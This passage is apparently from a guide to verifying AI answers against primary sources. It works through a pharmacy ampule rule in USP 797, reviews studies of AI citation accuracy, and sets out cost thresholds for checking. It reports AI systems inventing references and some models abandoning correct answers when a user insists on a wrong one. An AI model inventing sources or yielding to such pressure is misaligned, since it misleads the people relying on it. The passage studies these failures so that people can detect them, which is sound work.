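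A web search can easily lead to *Drafted USP &lt;797&gt;* (Acosta and Kalantar, 2019), a slide deck by two inspectors at California's pharmacy regulator that summarises a draft of the standard. The table of time limits on slide 45 gives single-dose containers six hours in ISO Class 5 air (the very clean air inside a filtered workstation) and one hour in unclassified air. An ampule is a single-dose container, so the answer appears to be one hour.

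However, the inspectors had added "*not ampules" directly under the words "Single-dose Container". Their slide is accurate on this point, and a reader gets the wrong answer only by missing the note. The reference answer of one hour also doesn't fit the sterile environment in the question, because the slide gives that time for ordinary air.

The primary source is USP's *Pharmaceutical Compounding—Sterile Preparations*, the standard pharmacists call USP 797. Section 15.1 of the version that became official on 1 May 2024 settles the matter: "Opened single-dose ampules must not be stored for any time period." The sentence before it allows up to 12 hours for a single-dose vial if staff puncture it only in ISO Class 5 or cleaner air and store it as the label requires.

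Confirming that the rule applies to this case takes a little more reading. The rule covers what remains in the ampule, and a dose already prepared from it has separate limits. For instance, the standard's immediate-use provisions say that staff must begin giving the dose within four hours of starting to prepare it, and must discard whatever is left in the single-dose container. A checker who confused the two could read the right document and still wrongly answer "four hours". The standard also uses the term "beyond-use date", which appeared in the test question, only for preparations that a pharmacy makes up, so the term doesn't apply to an opened ampule from a manufacturer.

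To see whether the rule is current, the checker can compare versions using two sets of state regulations. One of them, Iowa Administrative Code's *Utilization of single-dose and multiple-dose containers* (2007), lists all three limits side by side, which makes it fairly clear how someone could confuse them.

| Text | Vial in ISO Class 5 air | Single-dose container in poorer air | Opened ampule |
|---|---|---|---|
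| Iowa Administrative Code, 2007 | 6 hours | 1 hour | No storage |
| Acosta and Kalantar, on the draft, 2019 | 6 hours | 1 hour | Excluded from the table |
| USP, section 15.1, official May 2024 | 12 hours | No figure | No storage |

The limit for vials doubled, so the slide deck is out of date on vials, but the rule for ampules stayed the same. The California Code of Regulations section *Single-Dose and Multi-Dose Containers; Limitations on Use*, in the text current to January 2025, also restricts ampules to immediate use.

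The pharmacy's record could then read: "Claim: we may use an ampule for one hour after opening. Contradicted by USP 797, section 15.1, version official 1 May 2024", followed by the sentence quoted from the standard and the date of the check. The pharmacy should also note that it still has to look for later revisions of the standard. A pharmacy outside the United States would have to start from its own country's rules.

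FutureHouse also concluded that ampules are for immediate use, and an independent expert agreed. But FutureHouse said the one-hour limit applies to vials in sterile environments, which none of these texts supports. This error doesn't change the conclusion about ampules, but it shows why a checker should read the sources even when someone else has already corrected the answer, since a correction can also misstate them.

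FutureHouse thought that the slide deck might have misled the question's author, and reported that deep research tools (AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations) often get the one-hour figure from the same slide. Nobody has shown where the author got the figure, but a person and a search tool could both easily end up at the slide, because the deck is free, is on a regulator's website, and has the number in a table. The standard is a dense 33-page document, and its printed copies carry the notice "Do Not Distribute". Anyone who copies the number without the note below it makes the same mistake. If a pharmacist who remembers the slide asks an AI tool that has found it, the two will agree on an error that one sentence of the standard would reveal.

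### Leaving the page to judge it

A checker on an unfamiliar website has to decide how far to trust it before spending time on its contents. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates do this. The participants thought aloud as they judged live websites.

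In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional body for American children's doctors. The College is a small group whose founders broke with the Academy in 2002 over its support for adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website looked professional, and readers could not tell its size or origins from its name. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Many of the historians wavered between the two, and most of the students preferred the College.

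Although the historians weigh documents for a living, they and the students tended to stay on the page and study it closely, so they relied on things its owner controls, such as the logo, the layout and the web address. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to find out what other people had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time.

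The study is small, predates the routine use of chatbots for answers, and tested how people judge sources rather than whether they can verify a particular claim. Still, its lesson applies well to links in AI answers. Close reading is valuable once the checker has the right document. Before that, a minute spent finding out who wrote a page and what it summarises usually helps more than ten minutes reading the page itself. A pharmacist who noticed the word "Drafted" in the title of the slide deck would have looked for the final text.

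### How often AI citations hold up

Researchers have found that AI systems are much better at citing links that work than at citing pages that support the claim.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used software to open the links that ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to 100 research queries. Two of the systems were deep research tools and eight were ordinary models with web search. If a link failed, the software looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. Rao and colleagues counted a dead link as a page that had gone offline if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't.

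*DeepTRACE* (2025) audits public AI search engines and deep research tools to check whether the sources they cite support their statements.

| Measure | Models or engines with web search | Deep research tools |
|---|---|---|
| Links that don't open (Rao and colleagues) | 6.8% | 16.2% |
| Links that probably never existed (Rao and colleagues) | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| Accurate citations (*DeepTRACE*) | 40–68% | 79.1% for GPT-5, 72.3% for YouChat, 40.3% for Gemini |

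The two studies used different systems and questions, so it would be wrong to multiply these rates together, but the gap between them is large enough to matter. Even with the deep research tool that produced the most invented links, about 87 percent of links went to pages that exist or once existed. A checker who only confirms that a link leads to a real page on the right subject is therefore testing something AI systems already do fairly well.

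*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports from 14 models, scoring each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether the facts matched. Most links worked and most pages were relevant, but factual accuracy was the lowest score for every provider. Factual accuracy fell when the models searched more, while the other two scores held steady, so a large number of searches is no reason to check an answer less carefully.

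Products of the same type also differed widely, which the averages in the table don't show. In deep research mode, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently invented 13.3 percent of its links, compared with 3.5 percent for OpenAI's deep research tool, a lower rate than for most of the ordinary search models. About two-thirds of the OpenAI tool's dead links had once been real pages. A longer list of references did not mean better ones, as the Gemini tool supplied the most links per query, 113 on average, and had the highest rate of invention.

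The share of links that fail to open also differs by field. In a second test, Rao and colleagues collected 168,021 links from three models answering expert-written questions in 32 fields. Across the three models, 5.4 percent of links failed to open in business and 11.4 percent in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4 percent in mathematics but 17.4 percent in medicine, where GPT-5.1's rate was 7.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 5.3 percent. A team's good experience with a tool in one field therefore may not carry over to another.

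The invention rates are less certain than they look. Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But any real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, which raises the estimate. All of the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The figures are most useful for deciding which part of the check to spend time on.

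### How long a check takes

The time needed to check a claim varies so much that an average would be little help in planning. Software can test in seconds whether a link opens. Reading a passage that someone else has already found takes minutes. Warren and colleagues gave participants both documents and up to five minutes per claim. They added the limit after a pilot without one, in which people often focused on reading the evidence and ignored the AI's output.

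Finding and weighing the evidence can take far longer, up to hours for the hard claims in Huang and colleagues' project. Even at five minutes per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would take almost 17 hours, which is why marking the claims that matter comes early in the procedure.

Claims that rest on the same document are faster to check together. Someone who has opened section 15 of USP 797 to check a claim about ampules can check the limit for vials in a few more seconds, along with the 28 days that the standard generally allows for multiple-dose containers. Claims that something does not exist, such as "no trial has compared these drugs", are among the slowest to check, because the only way to confirm them is to keep searching until more searching seems pointless.

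A team can measure how long its own checks take by timing 20 typical ones, recording the time spent finding each source separately from the time spent reading it. If finding sources takes most of the time, a librarian or better database access will help more than another expert.

### When the source doesn't settle it

Primary sources can be wrong. West Midlands Police's own record of the Dutch briefing gave a higher number of officers than the Dutch commanders later did. A checker who corrected the police report from that record would have replaced one wrong number with another and cited a source for it. A record is good evidence of what its author wrote down, but its value as evidence of what happened depends on how the author knew. When the stakes are high, it is worth finding a second record by someone else.

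A single study may not represent its field, as with the paper on CHEK2 and breast cancer, so the scope of the source should match the scope of the claim. If the AI claims that a particular trial found a benefit, the report of that trial is the right source. If it claims that the treatment works, the checker needs the whole body of trials, and a systematic review (a study that collects and assesses all the research on a question) is usually the best place to start. A review describes other people's studies, so it helps to open one or two of the most important ones and see whether the review describes them correctly.

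A search can fail because the evidence doesn't exist or because the search can't reach it. FutureHouse also challenged the answer that adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feed on nectar. It found no good source for this, and a study of the stomach contents of related insects reported aphids and occasionally pollen but no nectar. That makes the claim doubtful, but someone may still have seen a snakefly drink nectar and recorded it where no keyword search will find it. How much a failed search proves depends on how complete the records are. The official results of a football competition should list every match, so a match's absence from them is very strong evidence that it wasn't played. The failed search for snakeflies feeding on nectar is weaker evidence, because there is no complete record of what insects eat.

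A journal may charge for the full article, and the abstract may leave out the detail that decides the question, such as which patients the researchers excluded. A library or the author can often supply a copy. If neither can, the claim remains unresolved, even if a free summary is available.

Many documents need an expert reader. Anyone can find the sentence about ampules in USP 797, but it takes some training to see that a prepared dose falls under different provisions, or to know whether a hospital's workstation counts as ISO Class 5. The expert who gave the AI's answer a vague "looks fine" can be very useful here if given the narrower job of reading the passage and explaining whether it covers this case. If the expert misreads it, someone else can check, because the passage is in the record.

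### Letting another AI do the check

Some of this work doesn't need a second AI system. Ordinary software can check whether a link opens, whether a reference number belongs to the stated title, and whether a quotation appears word for word in a document, and it does so the same way every time.

Rao and colleagues built a small program that checks links, and let three AI models use it to correct their own references. The share of links that failed fell from 16 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, had the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. The program also couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of those links in a real browser,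 89 percent were live or accessible, so a blocked link is not evidence that the AI invented it. Even when a link works, the page may not support the claim.

An AI system can also help with that question. FutureHouse used its literature search tool, together with human experts, to find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. But other AI tools given the ampule question found the slide deck and repeated the mistake. A second system that searches the same web can easily find the same secondary source, and then its agreement adds very little evidence that the answer is correct.

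Asking the first system to check itself has further problems. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that AI models had answered wrongly from memory, put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation, and tested whether evidence would lead the model to correct it. They used four models that anyone can download and run, and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked the pages that contain the answers.

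In one experiment, researchers gave four models passages containing the right answer. Three were hardly affected by their earlier mistake, even when the conversation stated it confidently. The fourth, Nemotron, answered 73.2 percent of the questions correctly without its earlier wrong answer in the conversation and 57.2 percent with it. When the researchers instead had the user insist on the wrong answer and ask for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3 percent. A second model, gpt-oss, dropped from 94.9 to 82.4 percent, though it more often declined to answer than accepted the wrong answer. Users apply similar pressure when they paste an answer into a chatbot and write "I'm fairly sure this is right, please confirm".

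The models had more trouble when they had to find the evidence themselves. Pagadala and colleagues put the page with the answer at the top of the first search results for two of the models, but the models still opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of attempts. Returning 20 results per search instead of five brought up more of the right pages but barely changed accuracy. An AI system may therefore never have opened a source it lists among its search results.

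Giving the model the decisive passage directly, rather than an irrelevant one, raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Nemotron would have gained more, but in 19 of 51 attempts it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though it had the evidence from the start.

The tests that put a page first or supplied the passage used only 25 or 26 questions per model, and the comparison of five and 20 results used 100. The researchers didn't test commercial chatbots, so the percentages may not hold for the systems most people use. But the failures are easy to look for in any system, and the results suggest how to set up the check. The checker should find the passage first, open a new conversation, and paste in the passage and the claim without mentioning who made the claim or whether anyone believes it. The checker should ask the AI whether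 the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it, and have it quote the words it relies on. A text search then shows whether those words are in the document.

For the ampule, that means pasting in all of section 15.1 and asking about one hour. If an AI system gets this wrong, it has misread a short paragraph, and a person can see that in less than a minute.

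## How the cost of an error sets the level of checking

A source check is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort. For the pharmacy with the half-used ampule, checking USP 797 is worth a few minutes because a wrong answer could put contaminated medicine into a patient. A date in private notes isn't worth that time. For decisions in between, a short calculation shows when a check is worthwhile.

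### The rule

Suppose a small firm asks an AI system whether it can claim a $200 tax credit, and the AI says yes. The firm's accountant gives a quick opinion, which is the cheap check. The firm can then claim the credit, forget about it, or pay someone to read the tax rules first. The best choice depends on four quantities:

- *w* is the probability that the AI's answer is right, given the accountant's opinion.
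- *c* is the cost of the source check.
- *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer.
- *M* is the loss from rejecting a right one, here the $200 credit.

If the firm accepts the answer, it loses *L* whenever the answer is wrong, so its expected loss (the average over many such decisions) is (1 − *w*)*L*. If it rejects the answer, its expected loss is *wM*. If it checks the source and the check is reliable, it pays *c* and then always decides correctly. Checking is therefore better than accepting when *c* < (1 − *w*)*L*, and better than rejecting when *c* < *wM*. Both conditions hold when:

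*c*/*M* < *w* < 1 − *c*/*L*

The firm should accept an answer when its probability of being right is above the upper limit, called the accept threshold, because further checking would cost more than it saves. Below the lower limit, the answer is so likely to be wrong that the firm should drop it without paying to check it.

### The rule in dollars

Paying a bookkeeper to read the tax rules costs $50. The lower limit is therefore 50/200, so the firm should drop any answer that is less than 25 percent likely to be right. The threshold for accepting an answer depends on what a false claim would cost, which might be a $500 penalty, a $1,000 penalty, or the loss of a $50,000 public contract.

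The probabilities in this table come from the earlier example of an AI that is right 90 percent of the time.

| Loss from a false claim | Accept threshold | Blind expert agrees (0.981) | Expert reads first and agrees (0.934) | Blind expert disagrees (0.614) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.90 | Accept | Accept | Check source |
| $1,000 | 0.95 | Accept | Check source | Check source |
| $50,000 | 0.999 | Check source | Check source | Check source |

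With $50,000 at risk, the firm should go straight to the rules without asking the accountant, whose opinion can't change the decision to check them. Even after blind agreement, accepting the AI's answer carries an expected loss of about $960, roughly 19 times the cost of reading the rules.

Doctors apply the same reasoning to medical tests. In an example from a National Academies Press text, the probability of disease after an exercise test is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. Many physicians would consider that difference too small to justify using the test for diagnosis. The test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the threshold for treatment.

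The same figures show how much the firm should be willing to pay for the accountant's opinion. The next table gives the average cost per answer, including source checks and losses from false claims but not the accountant's time.

| What the firm does | $500 loss | $1,000 loss | $50,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | $50 | $100 | $5,000 |
| Checks the source for every answer | $50 | $50 | $50 |
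| Checks only if the blind expert disagrees | $18.50 | $26 | $761 |
| Checks only if the expert who read first disagrees | $34.25 | $64.25 | $3,004 |

When a false claim costs $500, a blind answer from the accountant saves $31.50 on average, so it is worth buying only for less than that. When a false claim costs $1,000, a blind answer is worth up to $24. Having the accountant read the AI's answer and react to it is worth up to $15.75 when the error costs $500. It is worth nothing when the error costs $1,000, because the firm should then check the source whether or not the accountant agrees. Consulting an expert whose time is expensive may therefore cost more than it saves.

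### An old rule in medicine and a new one for AI

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two such thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and act on the result. Treating corresponds to accepting an AI answer, and testing corresponds to checking the source. A medical test can also injure the patient, so the doctor has to weigh that risk as well as the test's price.

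Kiyani and colleagues prove a similar result for AI output. Their "weak verification" is a fast, fallible check that scores each answer from 0 to 1, and their "strong verification" is a slow check that they treat as the truth. They first assume that the weak score is calibrated, so that, for example, 80 percent of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. The best policy is then to reject answers that score below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper one, and send the rest to the strong check.

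The proof compares three straight lines on a graph. As the score rises, the expected loss from accepting falls, the expected loss from rejecting rises, and the cost of a strong check stays the same, so the strong check can be the cheapest option only for scores in the middle. Kiyani and colleagues measure losses in units of one strong check. In dollars, their thresholds are exactly *c*/*M* and 1 − *c*/*L*.

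If 90 percent of answers are right, a checker who gives every answer a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. To be useful, a checker also has to be sharp, which means often giving scores close to 0 or 1.

For practical use, Kiyani and colleagues built an algorithm that doesn't need calibrated scores. The user sets the rates of false passes and false alarms they can tolerate, and the algorithm adjusts its thresholds as strong checks reveal mistakes. It also sends a small random share of the answers it would have accepted or rejected to the strong check. Wrong answers that it accepted would otherwise go undetected, which is also why human reviewers' decisions need the same kind of audit.

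One test of the algorithm used Sudoku puzzles, where a single wrong digit often makes the rest unsolvable. Accuracy was 33.6 percent without any strong checks and 44.2 percent with a strong check on every step, which took an average of 5.32 checks per puzzle. With both tolerated error rates set to 1 percent, the algorithm reached 43.1 percent with 2.87 strong checks, 46 percent fewer. At 5 percent, it reached 42.1 percent with 2.06, so about two strong checks per puzzle gave most of the gain in accuracy.

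The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in a set of mathematics questions. The algorithm reached 60 percent accuracy on these with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent and 2.8 checks when every answer got a strong check. The weak scores were less decisive on these problems, so more answers fell in the middle range. Similarly, experts' quick opinions should save a team the most source checks on questions the experts find easy.

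The algorithm controls error rates only on average over all answers. It could meet a 5 percent target overall while passing wrong answers of one kind at a much higher rate, which would be dangerous if that kind had the highest stakes. It is therefore safer to set separate thresholds for drug doses and appointment times, even if the same AI system answers questions about both.

A team may also have several cheap checks to choose from. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) extend the method to a pool of weak checks with different costs. Their algorithm learns which check to use as the questions change. On tasks in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, they report higher accuracy at lower cost than with any single weak check.

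### How long to check

The rule so far treats a source check as all or nothing, but people can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who is steadily more likely to find an error in an AI draft the longer they look. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and causes a loss of 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then not worth the time when fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error.

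Above that rate, every tenfold improvement in the AI saves the worker about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error. A worker who knows the AI has improved checks less, and in the model this exactly cancels the benefit of the AI making fewer errors. Accuracy improves only once the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check it. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that get through, which is another reason to paste the source passage next to each claim.

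The cancellation is exact only for the shape Lijo assumes for the search, though other shapes give roughly similar results. Still, it is a useful warning to teams that expect a new model to reduce their errors while they also cut back on checking.

### When the source check misses errors

People misread sources, and sources can be wrong. Let *m* be the share of wrong answers that the source check fails to catch. Checking then prevents only (1 − *m*) of the expected loss from accepting, so it is better than accepting when *c* < (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)*L*. The accept threshold becomes:

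1 − *c*/(*L*(1 − *m*))

If a $50 check misses 30 percent of errors, it buys less protection, so with a $1,000 loss the threshold for accepting the answer unchecked falls from 0.95 to about 0.93. Agreement from the expert who read first, at 0.934, would then be just enough, though the answer is no more likely to be correct than before.

A weaker check also raises the lower limit, because an answer that passes it may still be wrong. If the check raises no false alarms, the lower limit becomes (*c* + *mL*)/(*M* + *mL*). For the $50,000 loss and a check that misses 10 percent of errors, the limit is about 97 percent. The AI's answer is only 90 percent likely to be right before anyone gives an opinion, so the firm should give up the credit rather than rely on such a check and risk $50,000 to gain $200.

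This changes the earlier advice to skip the accountant. If the blind accountant agrees, the probability rises to 0.981 and the source check becomes worthwhile. If the accountant disagrees, the firm should drop the claim. With these figures, the accountant's opinion can now change the choice whenever the source check misses more than about 0.4 percent of errors. The calculation assumes that the accountant and the source check don't tend to miss the same errors. When a loss is very large and the gain is small, a team should go straight to the source only if the source settles the question outright, as section 15.1 of USP 797 did for the ampule.

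A source check adds almost no protection against omissions, because *m* is close to 1 for them. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules and guidance on AI, Williams (2026) observes that the only way to find an authority missing from a legal draft is to redo the research.

### Putting a value on the loss

*L* should include only losses that a check could prevent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a model of how workers use AI, adds the cost of redoing the task whenever a check finds an error. Suppose the firm needs an answer, and replacing a wrong one costs $250. A check that catches a $500 error then saves only $250, so the accept threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

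Whether an error can be undone often matters more than how bad it looks. If the firm can withdraw a false claim within a month without penalty, and would probably notice the mistake by then, *L* is small. If an AI system wrongly identifies a set of patient records as a duplicate and an administrator deletes the only copy, *L* is the full value of the records. An average can also understate a loss that someone can't recover from. A $50,000 loss that closes the firm is worse than a hundred losses of $500, so the firm should set *L* above $50,000.

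A source check isn't always worth making, even when a possible error would cause an enormous loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act on stored information, considers a perfect check when the stakes are arbitrarily high. Even then, the check is worthwhile only if it costs less than the avoidable loss from doing nothing (*c* < *wM* in the tax example). If the credit were worth $20 instead of $200, the firm should leave it unclaimed rather than pay $50 to read the rules, however severe the penalty.

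An error often harms someone other than the person who would have to spend time checking for it. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft with two wrong figures. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. On a timesheet, the second analyst looks far more productive, because whoever finds the wrong figures later has to deal with the consequences.

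*L* should therefore include everyone's losses. If a wrong answer costs an adviser $1,000 in embarrassment and lost business and costs the client $49,000, the total loss is $50,000, and the accept threshold is 0.999 rather than the 0.95 based on the adviser's loss alone. An adviser who counts only their own loss will accept answers that the client would have paid to have checked.

A deadline can raise the cost of checking, but it doesn't reduce the loss from a wrong answer. Suppose waiting for the bookkeeper costs the firm another $100, raising *c* to $150. With a $500 penalty, checking now costs more than it is expected to save, however likely the answer is to be right. The firm should accept the answer if it is more than about 71 percent likely to be right and otherwise reject it. At that threshold, the expected losses from accepting and rejecting are equal. If waiting costs nothing, the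 original thresholds still apply, even if everyone feels hurried.

People under pressure tend to skip checks. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied AI use at hackathons, events where teams build software in a very short time. Participants who preferred to review AI output in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short. Checking seemed to be among the steps they were most likely to cut. The study recommends planning for it from the start.

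### When nobody knows the probability

Almost nobody knows whether an answer is 93 or 98 percent likely to be right, so it is often easier to start from the highest tolerable error rate, which is *c*/*L*. This is one wrong answer in 10 for the $500 loss, one in 20 for the $1,000 loss and one in 1,000 for the $50,000 loss. An experienced reviewer may well know whether more than one in 20 of the answers they approve turn out to be wrong.

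Showing that the error rate is low enough takes many checks. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below some small figure, a team has to divide three by that figure and audit about that many answers without finding an error. That means 59 answers for a rate of one in 20 and almost 3,000 for one in 1,000. The audited answers must also be of the same kind as those the team wants to accept. Few teams will ever have 3,000 clean audits of one kind of question, so when an error could cause a very large loss, they should assume they can't justify skipping the source.

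Trusting an AI too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, counting the errors that get through. A worker who thinks it makes ten times as many loses about seven minutes to unnecessary checking. A worker who is unsure of the AI's error rate is therefore better off guessing too high than too low.

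Lijo also tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against companies' official filings. When the reviewer was told that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. Wrong figures got through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model that had been told what checks and errors cost, so it is not direct evidence about people.

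In law, Williams finds that studies measure how often particular tools fail but not how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. Without this evidence, a lawyer must either verify everything or accept significant risk. Williams lists options for when verification is costly, such as declining the task, doing it without AI, or checking only part of the output. The most useful is probably to divide the task and use AI only where its reliability is known and its output is easy to verify, which lowers *c* and makes *w* easier to estimate.

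The accept threshold depends only on how large the loss is compared with the cost of the check, so rough classes are enough for everyday use, and neither amount needs an exact figure. The classes below again assume an AI that is right about 90 percent of the time and experts like those in the example.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Tolerable error rate | Reasonable check | Clean audits needed to show the rate |
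|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the cost of a source check | Any | None | None |
| Up to 10 times the cost | 1 in 10 or higher | An expert reads the answer | Up to 29 |
| 10 to 50 times the cost | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 50 | A blind answer, then the source if they disagree | 29 to 149 |
| More than 50 times the cost, or impossible to undo | Below 1 in 50 | The source, plus an expert if the source leaves room for doubt | More than 149 |

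The class should depend on what someone will do with the answer, rather than on its subject. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people respond to AI-generated content, sets the stakes by subject when its simulated user decides whether to accept, verify or discard an item. It uses 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for requests for simple explanations. That may be adequate for simulating many users, but it is too crude for a single answer. An error in the year a drug first went on sale rarely matters, even though the subject is medicine, but a wrong answer to a casual question about mixing two cleaning products can kill someone. Where a profession or regulator has its own scale of risk, its requirements apply even if this calculation would allow less checking.

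### Does checking cancel the time AI saves?

If every answer needs a careful check, AI may save no time. Yuvaraj (2025) makes this argument about legal practice in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. AI can't tell whether its output is true and often can't show how it reached an answer, while lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. Any gain in efficiency therefore creates a matching need for manual verification, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible.

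Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a commentary for general readers. He cites a study in which AI tools built for law firms gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, which supports his argument, reports his view that automated checks don't remove the cost, because they may be unreliable and opaque in the same way as the AI tools.

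The argument is sound when a source check takes about as long as doing the work without AI. If an AI saves the firm $40 of research on each tax question but each check costs $50, the firm loses $10 per question when it has to check every answer. Uncaught errors also reduce the gain. Lijo calculates that a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but leads to three more uncaught errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

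Studies of other kinds of work show that checking can use up much of the time AI saves. In a survey of software developers, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3 percent of frequent AI users reported that AI had not reduced the time code reviews take. Lijo re-examines a study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025. He also contrasts two figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. In its announcement, OpenAI described AI models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once an expert reviewed every output and redid the failures.

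That is still a gain, and the tools in both studies are more than a year old. Newer models presumably leave less to redo but don't necessarily make the review faster. Lijo calculates that reviewing time alone would have limited GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, even if every output had been perfect.

Checking can increase without cancelling the time saved by using AI. In a small test described in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026), assessors wrote damage reports on medical devices with and without an AI system. With it, writing took half as long and research took a third less time, while the final review took twice as long. Total working time fell by 30 percent, though this figure is very uncertain because the test compared only three reports of each kind.

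In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practising lawyer also disputes Yuvaraj's comparison, arguing that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting from nothing. The lawyer adds that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take. A commenter answers that AI adds a new kind of work, because a lawyer can spend a long time searching for a case that doesn't exist, which rarely happens with a textbook citation.

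Both sides have a point, because only the time that checking adds counts against the time AI saves. If a lawyer would have read the ten leading cases anyway, reading them to check an AI draft adds very little time. Searching for two invented cases does add time, though much less if the lawyer can search a complete database by case number. Neither side has timed lawyers doing the same work with and without AI, so nobody knows how often checking cancels out the time saved.

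The paradox also applies much less to work that doesn't need a full check. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. In the tax example with a $500 penalty, the firm checks the source only when the blind accountant disagrees, which happens for 22 percent of answers. With $50,000 at risk, it has to check every answer. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for court filings and advice that a client will stake a great deal on, and weak as a claim about all legal work.

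### When checking becomes scarce

The burden of a check, *c*, also depends on what else the checker could be doing. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) includes this in a model of readers who can trust, verify or ignore each paper. The reader knows only the author's reputation, which is the probability that the paper is correct. Using a correct paper is worth *V* and using a wrong one does damage *D*. Readers verify papers when the author's reputation is between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*, trust them above this range and ignore them below it. This is the same rule as in the tax example, with reputation as the low-effort check.

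In Kuhle's model, AI makes papers easier to write, so authors write more of them, but readers have the same amount of time to check them. Every paper a reader verifies takes time from a growing number of others, so *c* rises and the range that readers verify shrinks from both ends. The range shrinks the same way in the tax example. With a $500 penalty, the firm checks answers between 0.25 and 0.90 when a check costs $50, but only those between 0.50 and 0.80 when it costs $100. At about $143 the range disappears, and the firm accepts or rejects every answer based on the cheap check alone.

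For research, this means that readers don't check papers by established authors and don't read papers by unknown ones. Kuhle points to an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees judged a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior co-author. Rejection was recommended by 23 percent of referees when the paper named only the laureate, 48 percent when it named neither author, and 65 percent when it named only the junior author. The experiment shows that reputation strongly affects reviewers, but it didn't test whether a large increase in the number of papers makes the effect worse, and Kuhle's model includes no data on that question.

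A team using AI may face the same pressure. As it asks for more answers with the same number of reviewers, it will probably stop checking answers from a tool with a good record and the kinds of answers it already trusts. That may be the best use of limited time, but more wrong answers will get through even if the tool's error rate stays the same. The opposite can also happen in Kuhle's model. If AI reduces the work of checking papers faster than the work of writing them, readers go back to checking papers by established authors and reading papers by unknown ones.

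## Borderline evidence and expert disagreement

People are most likely to ask an expert about an AI answer when the answer could reasonably go either way. Experts also disagree most in these cases, which makes one expert's agreement least informative. Any pharmacist will give the same standard dose for a common painkiller, but if an AI recommends surgery for a back problem that might heal by itself, whether an expert agrees may depend on which surgeon the patient asks.

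Someone who consults only a few experts can easily miss a split in the profession. Suppose 60 percent of qualified experts would accept an answer and 40 percent would reject it. Asking one expert can't reveal the split. Two experts picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time (36 percent both accept, 16 percent both reject). Three will be unanimous 28 percent of the time, and five about 9 percent. A second opinion that matches the first is therefore weak evidence that the whole profession agrees.

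### How often physicians disagree about AI answers

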